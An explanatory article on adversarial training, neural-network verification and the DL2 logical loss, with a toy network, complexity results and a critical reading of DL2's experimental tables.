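# Training neural networks with logical and verified losses: DL2, certified training and the price of a robustness guarantee

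## What it means to train for a property that can be proved

Developers train a neural network on examples, which are inputs paired with the answers they want. They compute a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce it. This procedure doesn't guarantee how the network will behave on other inputs, but developers often know how it should behave on some of them. They may know that a picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign when every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker, or that a collision-avoidance system should never report a clear path while another aircraft is straight ahead and closing.

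Statements like these are properties, and there are two main ways to put one into training. A logical loss, such as the one in the 2019 system DL2, translates a logical formula into a number that training can push towards zero. Certified training computes the loss from bounds that cover every input the property concerns, so that a program can later prove that the finished network has the property. Researchers usually compare both with adversarial training, which attacks the network while it learns and corrects the errors the attack finds. This improves robustness considerably but doesn't provide a proof of it.

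Most of this work concerns image classifiers and small changes to images, so the basic vocabulary comes from there.

### Classifiers, margins and local robustness

A classifier takes a list of numbers (for a greyscale image, the brightness of each pixel) and returns one score per class. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines the network that computes these scores as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function. The most important activation here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

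The network's last layer outputs a score for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax can turn the logits into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so the prediction stays the same. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so a positive margin means the classification is correct. If a network gives a photo of a dog logits of 4.1 for "dog", 3.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "horse", the margin is 0.5. If the photo had shown a cat, the same logits would give a margin of −0.5.

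The input region is the set of inputs over which a property must hold. For images it is usually an ε-ball, the set of all images x′ in which no pixel differs from the original x by more than ε, written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. This "ball" is actually a cube. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, researchers commonly use ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Such a region contains too many images to check one by one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the cube around it has 2^784 corners alone.

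Local robustness at x is then the formula

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ margin(x′) > 0.

Definitions of robustness vary a little. The one above follows De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, who require the network to predict the correct class throughout the region. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, require only that x′ get the same label as x, so a network that gives both the same wrong label also meets the condition. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, require that the output change by no more than a small constant. They also point out that robustness needs its own treatment in training because the formula ranges over vectors outside the data set, so a network cannot learn it from the data alone.

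The guarantee is local because the formula covers only the area around one known image. A developer would like a guarantee for every image the network will be given in use, but usually nobody has a mathematical definition of that set, so small regions around known images stand in for it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy example will help here and in later sections. Its input is a single number x between −1 and 1, which one can read as an ε-ball of radius 1 around x = 0. It has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is the margin

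m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The property is m ≥ 0 for every x in [−1, 1]. ReLU(−x) is zero for positive x and ReLU(x) is zero for negative x, so the two neurons add up to |x| and m = 1.5 − |x|. The margin is smallest at x = −1 and x = 1, where it equals 0.5, so the property holds on the whole interval. We can use this exact minimum to judge any method that works without computing the whole curve.

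### Training on the worst input an attack can find

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the data small. They put a maximum inside the average:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over x′ in the region around x of L(θ, x′, y) ].

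Here y is the correct label and L the loss. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any input in the region can cause. If it is close to zero, no allowed change to the image fools the network. But the loss, as a function of the image, has many separate peaks, and for a large network nobody can compute the highest one exactly.

Adversarial training replaces the maximum with the best point that an attack can find. The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD (here it climbs, since the attacker wants a high loss). For each training image it runs as follows:

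1. Pick a random starting point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the parameters fixed.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so as to raise the loss.
4. Move any pixel that has left the region back to the region's edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the final image.

The training step then treats this final image as an ordinary example with the original label and adjusts the parameters to lower its loss. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 attack steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with 7 steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

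Danskin's theorem implies that lowering the loss at the attacked image also lowers the worst-case loss, provided the function is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for ReLU networks under PGD, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They justify the method empirically, by showing that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

On the toy network, the attack pushes x away from zero because that lowers the margin. From x = 0.2 with a step size of 0.5, it goes to 0.7, then to 1.2, which step 4 brings back to 1. There m = 0.5, which is the true minimum. If the attack starts at exactly x = 0, it never moves and returns a margin of 1.5, because standard software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero and the gradient vanishes. A random start makes this very unlikely in one dimension, but in a network with thousands of neurons the gradient can fail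 to guide the attack to the minimum in many more ways.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that PGD is a strong attack. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, but acknowledged that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find.

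Their own MNIST results show how much a robustness score depends on the strength of the attack. The same network classified 93.2% of test images correctly under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, 90.4% under 40 steps with 20 restarts and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Since the network was unchanged, some of the images that counted as safe under the weakest attack had never been safe. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when the attack went from 7 steps to 20.

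So an attack may fail because the network is robust or because the attack is too weak. De Palma and colleagues recall that several defences that looked robust when first tested were later broken by stronger or different attacks. Adversarial training still helps considerably. An MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 6.4% under a single gradient step, and adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to about 89%. But proving a claim about every image in a region requires a method that accounts for all of them.

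### Sound, incomplete and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, and tries to prove that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for all x. For local robustness, P is "x′ lies in the ε-ball" and Q is "the margin is positive". A single input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample, which disproves the implication.

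A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, so its proofs can serve as guarantees. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers often model a network using real numbers, while the deployed program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The proof then applies to an idealised version of the network, and someone must still show that the property holds despite the rounding.

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the region. If the bound is positive, the network is robust there. If it is negative, either a real counterexample exists or the bound is too loose, and the result does not show which. Incomplete verifiers are fast. The simplest, interval bound propagation, takes little more computation than running the network and is covered in a later section.

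A complete verifier decides every case if it has enough time. Most current ones use branch and bound. They first run an incomplete verifier, and if its lower bound is negative, they pick a ReLU and split the problem by the sign of its input. The ReLU passes its input on unchanged in one half and outputs zero in the other. Because it is linear in each half, the bounds there tend to be tighter. The verifier discards a half once its lower bound is positive, stops if an attack finds a counterexample in it, and otherwise splits it again. One split is enough for the toy network, because the margin is 1.5 − x when x ≥ 0 and 1.5 + x when x ≤ 0, and neither can go below 0.5.

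Real networks need far more splits, and the number grows with the size of the region. Katz and colleagues tested their complete verifier on a network with 300 ReLUs, tiny by today's standards, from an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. For one input, the proof of robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at radius 0.1. Verifiers can now handle much larger image networks, but they still mostly cannot verify networks that have had only adversarial training.

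### Why exact verification is hard

Better engineering helps but probably cannot remove one obstacle. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The proof shows that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Katz and colleagues gave a version in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) found a flaw in it, which they describe in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The part of the network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also let intermediate values through. Their repaired construction needs only one hidden layer.

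The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables in a 3-SAT problem. Each input x feeds two neurons, ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½), which are the toy network's pair shifted by a half. Their sum is |x − ½|, which reaches ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Each clause has a neuron that outputs 0 if at least one of the clause's three conditions is true and 1 if all three are false. The network's output is the sum of the variable neurons minus the sum of the clause neurons. It can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause neuron outputs 0, in which case the inputs solve the 3-SAT problem. A program that can always decide whether the output reaches n/2 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

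*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even for deep ReLU networks only four neurons wide, which leaves little hope that narrow networks are easier than wide ones.

Bollig translates a ReLU with input z and output y into logic as "z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z". The difficulty comes from the "or". Fixing which side applies for every ReLU leaves a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, but k undecided ReLUs leave up to 2^k combinations.

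NP-completeness alone does not imply that exact verification must take exponential time. That claim relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof in Lean. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider did not examine the proof itself but found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, for a weaker bound that is still below exponential. The refutation changes little for verification in practice, because Szeider calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could ever store.

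These are all worst-case results, about the hardest networks one could construct. A particular network may still be easy to verify, and certified training exists because developers can choose which network they end up with.

### Three losses in order

The attack and the verifier each supply a substitute for the worst-case loss that nobody can compute, and the two err in opposite directions:

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

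The adversarial loss is the loss at the point the attack found. That point lies in the region, so its loss cannot exceed the region's maximum.

A verified loss can be built from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If zᵢ is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of another class i, the cross-entropy is log(1 + Σ e^(−zᵢ)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It depends only on these differences, and it rises whenever one of them falls. Replacing each zᵢ with a lower bound that a sound verifier supplies for the whole region therefore gives a value at least as high as the loss at any input in the region. De Palma and colleagues state these two properties of the loss as an explicit assumption, since the inequality can fail without them.

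The verified loss can exceed the worst-case loss even when every bound is exact, because it combines worst cases that usually come from different images. The image that brings a dog closest to "cat" is usually not the one that brings it closest to "horse", but the verified loss is calculated as if a single image did both.

With a single wrong class, the formula becomes log(1 + e^(−m)). For the toy network, an attack stuck at x = 0 gives an adversarial loss of 0.20, while the worst-case loss, at m = 0.5, is 0.47. A verifier that could prove only m ≥ 0 would give a verified loss of 0.69.

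For training, whether an estimate of the worst-case loss is too low or too high matters more than how far off it is. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which may stay well above that bound. The same is true of a logical loss if training evaluates it only at inputs that a search has found. Certified training, in its original form, minimises an upper bound, which the worst-case loss cannot exceed. Once this verified loss at an image is below log 2, about 0.69, the lower bound on the correct class's margin over every other class must be positive, so the network is provably robust there. However, a loose upper bound penalises the network for errors that no input can cause. A network can reduce this penalty by becoming simpler to bound, but this often makes it less accurate.

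### Clean, adversarial and certified accuracy

Researchers compare trained networks on three measures, which *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) defines in the usual way. Clean accuracy, which the paper calls natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share for which a given attack finds no error in the input region. Certified accuracy is the share for which a sound verifier proves that the network classifies the whole region correctly.

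The share of test images on which a network is truly robust lies between its certified accuracy and its adversarial accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained with ε = 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 78.8%, an adversarial accuracy of 67.7% and a certified accuracy of 64.4%. For the 3.3% of images between the last two figures, the attack found no error, but the verifier could not prove that none exists.

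Extra computing time can only lower adversarial accuracy and raise certified accuracy, so both figures depend on the attack and the verifier as well as on the network. Mao and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. It is hard to compare certified accuracy from a complete verifier given that much time with certified accuracy from a fast incomplete one, even at the same ε on the same test images.

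## DL2: turning a logical constraint into a training loss

Adversarial training uses a loss written by hand for one property, so anyone who wants a different property has to write a new loss. They might want, for example, a network that may mistake a boy for a man but never for a bicycle. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic, automates this step by translating a logical formula into a loss that is zero when the formula is true and positive when it is false.

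Researchers call a set of translation rules like this a differentiable logic. Several exist, but DL2 is a good place to start because its rules fit in a small table and later researchers tend to compare their own logics with it.

### The translation rules

A DL2 formula consists of comparisons between terms. A term can be any real-valued function of the inputs and the network's parameters that is differentiable almost everywhere, such as a pixel, a logit or the sum of five output probabilities. Kinks like the one in ReLU at zero are therefore allowed. The following rules define L(A), the loss of a formula A.

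| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| t ≠ t′ | ξ if t = t′, otherwise 0 |
| t = t′ | the loss of "t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t" |
| t < t′ | the loss of "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′" |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) · L(B) |

The loss for t ≤ t′, known as a hinge, is zero while the comparison holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation. For t = t′, the hinges for t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t add up to the absolute difference between t and t′. Fischer and colleagues set the positive constant ξ to 1 in all their experiments and found that its value had little impact. This makes sense because the ξ term is non-zero only when two numbers are exactly equal and has no slope anywhere else, so in practice DL2 treats "less than" and "at most" almost identically.

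DL2 has no separate rule for negation. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the range of the loss, which runs from 0 to infinity, with only 0 meaning "true". The formula x ≤ 5 has loss 0 at both x = 4.9 and x = 1. Its negation, x > 5, has loss 0.1 at x = 4.9 and 4 at x = 1, and no rule could compute these two different values from the same loss of 0.

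DL2 therefore rewrites a formula until every "not" is gone. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B", "not (A or B)" becomes "not A, and not B", and a double negation cancels. For comparisons, "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes t′ < t, "not (t < t′)" becomes t′ ≤ t, "not (t = t′)" becomes t ≠ t′, and "not (t ≠ t′)" becomes t = t′. An implication "if A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B", so its loss is L(not A) · L(B).

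### Why zero loss means the formula is true

The central theorem of the DL2 paper is that the loss L(φ) is zero if and only if the formula φ holds. The proof is by induction on the structure of φ.

The formula is first rewritten in logically equivalent steps, each moving a "not" closer to the comparisons, until no negation remains. For a single comparison, max(t − t′, 0) is zero exactly when t ≤ t′, and the ξ term is zero exactly when t and t′ differ. If the theorem holds for A and for B, it also holds for "A and B" and for "A or B". Neither loss can be negative, so L(A) + L(B) is zero exactly when both losses are zero, which means that A and B both hold. L(A) · L(B) is zero exactly when at least one of the losses is zero, which means that A or B holds. The theorem therefore holds for formulas of any size.

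Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, checked the soundness of DL2 with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. They covered formulas without negation and flipped the sign of the loss, so that false formulas get negative values. The argument for DL2 is simple and nobody seriously doubted it, but the project also found errors in pen-and-paper proofs about other logics. A follow-up, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), added a calculus for deriving DL2 formulas from one another and a proof that the calculus is sound.

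The theorem applies to a formula once every input and parameter in it has a definite value. DL2's constraint language does not include "for all inputs". DL2 handles such quantifiers empirically, outside the logic (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, 2023). Local robustness begins with "for all x′", so a zero loss at one x′ proves the inequality only at that x′.

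### A worked example

An example is the formula "p < 0.1 or p > 0.9", where p is a probability that the network outputs. When p = 0.3, it is 0.2 above the first bound and 0.6 below the second, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Between 0.1 and 0.9 the loss is (p − 0.1)(0.9 − p), and its slope is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.3 the slope is 0.4, so gradient descent lowers p towards 0.1, the nearer of the two thresholds where the formula becomes true. This slope is the difference between two terms, 0.6 pushing p down and 0.2 pushing it up. The product rule multiplies each factor's gradient by the other factor, so the half of the formula that is closer to true has the stronger effect.

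At p = 0.5 the pulls cancel, so the gradient is zero even though the loss is at its maximum, 0.16. A search that started at exactly 0.5 would never leave, but even a tiny change in p would get it moving, so this point is harmless. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* that DL2's sums and products can also lead to harmful stationary points.

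Fischer and colleagues used a different example to compare DL2 with probabilistic soft logic (PSL), an older system that works with values between 0 and 1. The formula requires two numbers, x₀ and x₁, both to equal 1. PSL translates it into max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). At the starting point (0.2, 0.2), x₀ + x₁ − 1 is −0.6, so the maximum is 0 and small changes to either number don't affect it. The gradient is therefore zero, and optimisation cannot progress even though the formula is false. DL2 translates the formula into |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, which is 1.6 at the same point and has gradient (−1, −1). Gradient descent then reaches the solution in eight steps of size 0.1.

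The DL2 paper calls the PSL expression a loss, although it equals 1 at the solution and looks more like a degree of truth to be maximised. Whether it is minimised or maximised, the expression is flat wherever x₀ + x₁ is below 1, which is half of the unit square, and training can get stuck there. DL2 also has a zero gradient at p = 0.5, but a single point where training can get stuck is a much smaller problem than half the square.

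### Losses above zero

The theorem applies only to a loss of exactly zero, but during training the logical loss competes with the ordinary one and usually stays positive on some examples. Li and colleagues show that a smaller positive loss does not necessarily mean that the network is closer to satisfying the formula.

For example, let x = 0.5 and y = 3. The formula "x ≤ 0" has a loss of 0.5. The formula "x ≤ 0 or y ≤ 0" is easier to satisfy, because it is true whenever the first is, but its loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, three times as high. The loss also depends on how a formula is worded. "A and A" means the same as "A" but has twice the loss, so a developer who states a requirement twice, perhaps without noticing, doubles its weight in training.

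Implications have a more practical weakness, which Li and colleagues call shortcut satisfaction. The loss of "if A then B" is L(not A) · L(B), and training can bring it to zero by making A false, since an implication with a false premise is true. Li and colleagues removed the labels from all the sixes in a set of handwritten digits and replaced them with the rule that if the network classifies an image as a 9 after a 180-degree rotation, the image is a 6. Training with DL2 tended to make the network stop classifying rotated images as nines, including rotated sixes. The rule then held for every image but taught the network nothing about sixes.

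### Training as a game against a search

Many useful constraints concern inputs outside the data set, such as all the images in an ε-ball. Fischer and colleagues write these as φ(x, z, θ), where x is one or more training examples, z ranges over the inputs the constraint covers, and θ is the network's parameters. They look for the θ that maximizes the probability that a randomly drawn x has no counterexample, meaning no z that violates φ.

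This turns training into a game with two players. With θ fixed, an adversary searches for a z that violates φ. An optimiser then changes θ so that φ holds at that z. Both players use the translation into losses:

- the adversary looks for z* that minimises L(not φ)(x, z, θ);
- the optimiser looks for θ that minimises the average of L(φ)(x, z*, θ) over the training examples.

By the theorem, L(not φ) is zero exactly when z is a counterexample, so the adversary has a clear target.

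In this form the adversary's problem is often hard to solve. Suppose the constraint is that the logit of the correct class exceeds a threshold δ whenever z is within ε of x. A counterexample must lie in the ball and have a logit of at most δ, so the adversary has to minimise

max(‖x − z‖∞ − ε, 0) + max(logit(z) − δ, 0).

The two terms have different scales. With pixels between 0 and 1, the distance term is at most 1, while the logit may be 10 above the threshold. Gradient descent then concentrates on reducing one term and makes little progress on the other. It may find an image that the network misclassifies but that lies far outside the ball, which makes it useless as a counterexample.

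DL2 avoids the trade-off by removing the ball constraint from the loss. It looks for conditions that confine z to a convex set whose nearest point to z can be found quickly. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Boxes, line segments and several kinds of ball qualify. DL2 deletes these conditions from the negated formula and enforces them by projecting z back to the nearest point in the set after each step, as PGD does for an ε-ball.

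The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, runs as follows:

1. Split the negated constraint into a convex set B and a remaining formula ψ.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples.
3. For each example, use PGD inside B to find a z* at which L(ψ) is as low as possible.
4. Compute L(φ) at z* and adjust θ by one gradient step to reduce it.
5. Return to step 2 until training ends.

If the constraint has no z, step 3, the search, is unnecessary. In the experiments on images, Fischer and colleagues added cross-entropy to the logical loss so that the network also learned to classify. They gave the logical part a weight between 0.01 and 0.2 in the fully labelled experiments.

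We can work through a round of this on the toy network from the previous section, with its constant lowered from 1.5 to 0.8. The margin is then 0.8 − |x|, and the property m ≥ 0 fails wherever |x| is above 0.8. A training example at x = 0.2 has a margin of 0.6, so its logical loss is zero. The adversary tries to lower max(m, 0). From 0.2 it reaches x = 1 in two steps, as the attack on the original network did. This is a counterexample because the margin there is −0.2, which makes L(φ) 0.2. If training adjusts only the constant, a step with learning rate 0.1 raises it to 0.9. A second round raises it to 1.0, and the property holds on the whole interval.

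The adversary stops at the first counterexample it finds, even if a worse one is nearby, because L(ψ) and its gradient are both zero there. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack keeps trying to increase the loss after it finds a counterexample.

### Adversarial training as a special case

Cross-entropy is a differentiable function of the input and the parameters, so DL2 constraints can include it as a term. One such constraint requires the cross-entropy to be at most 0 at every z in the ε-ball. Since cross-entropy is never negative, the hinge max(cross-entropy − 0, 0) equals the cross-entropy. Affeldt and colleagues (2024) describe DL2's training as minimising, over θ, the highest logical loss in the input region. With this constraint, that is the objective of Mądry and colleagues.

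The match with Algorithm 1 is looser. A network's cross-entropy is practically always a little above 0, so if the constraint required it to be 0, every image in the ball would already be a counterexample and the adversary would not need to move. Fischer and colleagues' robustness constraint only requires the log-probability of the correct class to stay above a threshold at every valid image in the ball. The adversary lowers this log-probability, which is the same as raising the cross-entropy, until the log-probability drops below the threshold, and the training step pushes it back up. This is adversarial training with a cut-off, since images whose log-probability stays above the threshold add nothing to the logical loss.

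### Asking a trained network for examples

The same translation can be used to search for inputs without any training. DL2 includes a query language modelled on SQL, the standard language for databases, in which a user can ask for an image that one network classifies as an 8 and another as a 9, with its top nine rows copied from a given picture. The system compiles the conditions into a loss and minimises it over the image with L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that is slower but more sophisticated than plain gradient descent. It passes simple limits on pixels directly to the optimiser, which in one query about a CIFAR-10 image removes 6,144 comparisons and leaves a loss with 11 terms. Fischer and colleagues ran 18 kinds of query on networks for five image data sets, with a limit of two minutes each, and the system completed 835 of 880. On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, 28 of the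 29 failures came from the three kinds of query most like a robustness check, which search for a misclassified image within a small distance of a given one.

### Experiments with few labels or none

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 groups such as trees or people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman). Fischer and colleagues kept the labels on 20% of the training images, ignored them on 60% and reserved the rest for validation. For each group, they added up the probabilities of its classes and required the total to be either very small or very close to 1. Since all the probabilities sum to 1, a network can satisfy this constraint only by assigning nearly all of the probability to one group. The formula is an "and" of 20 "or"s, so its loss is a sum of 20 products like the one in the worked example.

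They trained a standard image network, VGG-16, with cross-entropy on the labelled images and the logical loss on the unlabelled ones. Compared with a network trained only on the labelled images, the share of test images that satisfied the constraint rose from 74.80% to 90.85%, and classification accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 2.2-point accuracy gain is. The constraint also doesn't specify which group the network should be confident in. A network that confidently classifies a boy as a tree fully satisfies it, so the increase to 90.85% is mostly evidence that the network became more confident.

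Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021) applied DL2 to the same groups in their own set-up for *MultiplexNet*. The constraint held in 85.8% of cases, and accuracy was 75.3% on classes and 84.3% on groups. They argue that a penalty in the loss is unsuitable where safety requires a constraint to hold every time, because training minimises the data loss and the penalty together and may leave some violations.

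Another experiment used no labels. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict the length of the shortest path from a source vertex to every other vertex in a graph. They generated connected graphs with 15 vertices, 300 for training and 150 each for validation and testing, and used a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The constraint requires the source to have distance 0, no distance to be negative, and no edge to add more than 1 to the distance. A further clause, an "or" over edges, requires steps of exactly 1, which rules out predicting zero for every vertex.

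The mean squared error was 0.1030, compared with 0.0895 for the same network trained on the correct distances and 0.6680 for a baseline that always answers 1. This is probably the most impressive result in the paper, but it depends on a constraint that only the true distances satisfy. The edge rule means no distance can be too long. Every vertex except the source must also have a neighbour exactly one step closer, and following these neighbours back to the source means no distance can be too short. The formula therefore contains as much information as the labels, which is true of few specifications for real tasks.

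### Experiments with full labels

The largest set of experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Fischer and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, with and without a constraint. Training-set constraints concern only images from the data set, while global constraints also involve an input z, which the adversary has to search for.

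There were four families of constraint:

- **Robustness.** In the training-set version, two images that are close together must get similar output probabilities. The global version is the threshold on the correct class described above, with ε = 0.3.
- **Lipschitz.** The distance between the logits for two images must be less than a constant times the distance between the images. The global version extends this to all valid images near the two.
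- **Similarity.** A car must get a higher logit for "truck" than for "dog", and four similar rules cover deer, planes, dogs and cats. The global version extends this to images near the original.
- **Segment.** If an image lies on the line between two nearby training images with different labels, its output probabilities must lie close to the corresponding mixture of theirs. Fischer and colleagues first compressed the images to 40 numbers, because a straight line between two raw images rarely passes through anything meaningful.

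The table gives percentages without DL2 and then with it.

| Constraint | Data set | Clean accuracy | Constraint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, training set | MNIST | 99.57 → 98.26 | 97.90 → 99.41 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.33 → 88.13 | 94.50 → 98.36 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 → 89.46 | 91.39 → 95.46 |
| Robustness, global | MNIST | 99.56 → 99.60 | 0.00 → 99.96 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.56 → 92.93 | 0.00 → 99.91 |
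| | CIFAR-10 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 0.00 → 99.95 |
| Lipschitz, training set | MNIST | 99.54 → 97.90 | 9.65 → 99.90 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.66 → 89.08 | 5.62 → 99.78 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 91.39 → 90.57 | 5.00 → 99.41 |
| Lipschitz, global | MNIST | 99.62 → 99.56 | 0.00 → 100.00 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79 → 81.10 | 0.00 → 98.64 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 → 92.05 | 0.00 → 99.55 |
| Similarity, training set | CIFAR-10 | 91.69 → 91.91 | 93.67 → 99.68 |
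| Similarity, global | CIFAR-10 | 91.89 → 88.99 | 50.47 → 99.42 |
| Segment, global | MNIST | 98.27 → 97.60 | 17.58 → 42.19 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 88.58 → 87.77 | 21.24 → 53.16 |

Constraint accuracy rose in every row, often from near zero to nearly 100%. The clear failure was the segment constraint, which the MNIST network satisfied less than half the time even after training on it, and the Fashion-MNIST network only slightly more than half the time.

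The loss of clean accuracy is slight in most results, as Fischer and colleagues say, but the global Lipschitz constraint lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 11.69 points. The training-set robustness constraint lowered it by 4.20 points on the same data.

Some of the baseline scores include cases that satisfy the constraint only because its premise is false. The five similarity rules have premises such as "the image shows a car", which together cover five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the other half of the images satisfy the rules automatically. A baseline of 50.47% on the global version means the ordinary network failed on nearly every image to which a rule applied, so DL2's improvement there is larger than it appears in the table. For the training-set robustness constraint, the premise is that two images are close. Pairs that are far apart count as successes whatever the network does,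 which probably explains why the baselines were already above 90%.

### What constraint accuracy measures

The DL2 paper never defines constraint accuracy, though the form of each constraint limits what it could be. Checking a constraint without a z, like the one on CIFAR-100 groups, only requires evaluating the formula on each image or pair. The result is exact for those images but is weak evidence about others.

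A global constraint covers far too many images to check them all, so the reported figure must come from a limited search, presumably the PGD adversary from training, for which the appendix lists between 5 and 50 steps. If so, constraint accuracy is the share of examples on which the search found no violation. Like adversarial accuracy, it proves nothing about inputs the search did not try. The 0.00% baselines are therefore much stronger evidence than the figures near 100%, because each violation is a concrete counterexample.

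The global robustness rows have a further problem. The appendix gives the threshold as 0.52, which must be a probability, since the logarithm of a probability cannot be positive. The constraint therefore requires the correct class to have a probability above 0.52 throughout the ball. The original image lies in its own ball, so a network that misclassifies the image violates the constraint. This means true constraint accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same set of labelled images. Yet the table reports a higher constraint accuracy than clean accuracy on all three data sets, including 99.95% against 92.18% on CIFAR-10.

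The 99.95% can't be the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. The radius of 0.3 makes that reading even less believable, because the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues already failed on more than half the images under 20 steps of PGD at about a tenth of that radius. The DL2 paper may have measured constraint accuracy on training images, or against the network's own prediction instead of the true label, or with a search that missed obvious violations.

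Model selection also adds a small bias. For each row, Fischer and colleagues reported the network with the highest product of clean and constraint accuracy among the last 25 epochs, which favours epochs where both happened to be high.

### The cost in training time

Fischer and colleagues estimate DL2's overhead at roughly 2 times for training-set constraints and 10 times for global ones. Their timings for training-set constraints fit this estimate well, with ratios between 1.6 and 2.5, but the ratios for global constraints vary widely. On CIFAR-10, where the adversary took between 5 and 10 steps, an epoch took 7 to 11 times as long as without DL2. On MNIST, where the adversary took 50 steps for the robustness constraint, the time per epoch rose from 14.23 to 866.19 seconds, a factor of 61. At that rate, 200 epochs take about two days instead of 47 minutes.

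Most of the computation time probably goes to the forward and backward pass in each step of the search, as it does in adversarial training. The paper attributes it to the projection steps, but for a box, projection only clips each pixel to its limits.

### When the loss reaches zero

For the original toy network, with margin m = 1.5 − |x|, the DL2 loss for the constraint m ≥ 0 is max(−m, 0). The margin never falls below 0.5, so the loss and its gradient with respect to every weight are zero at every input in the interval, and the constraint has no further influence on training. That is reasonable here because the property holds, but the computed loss is also zero when a network has counterexamples that the adversary fails to find.

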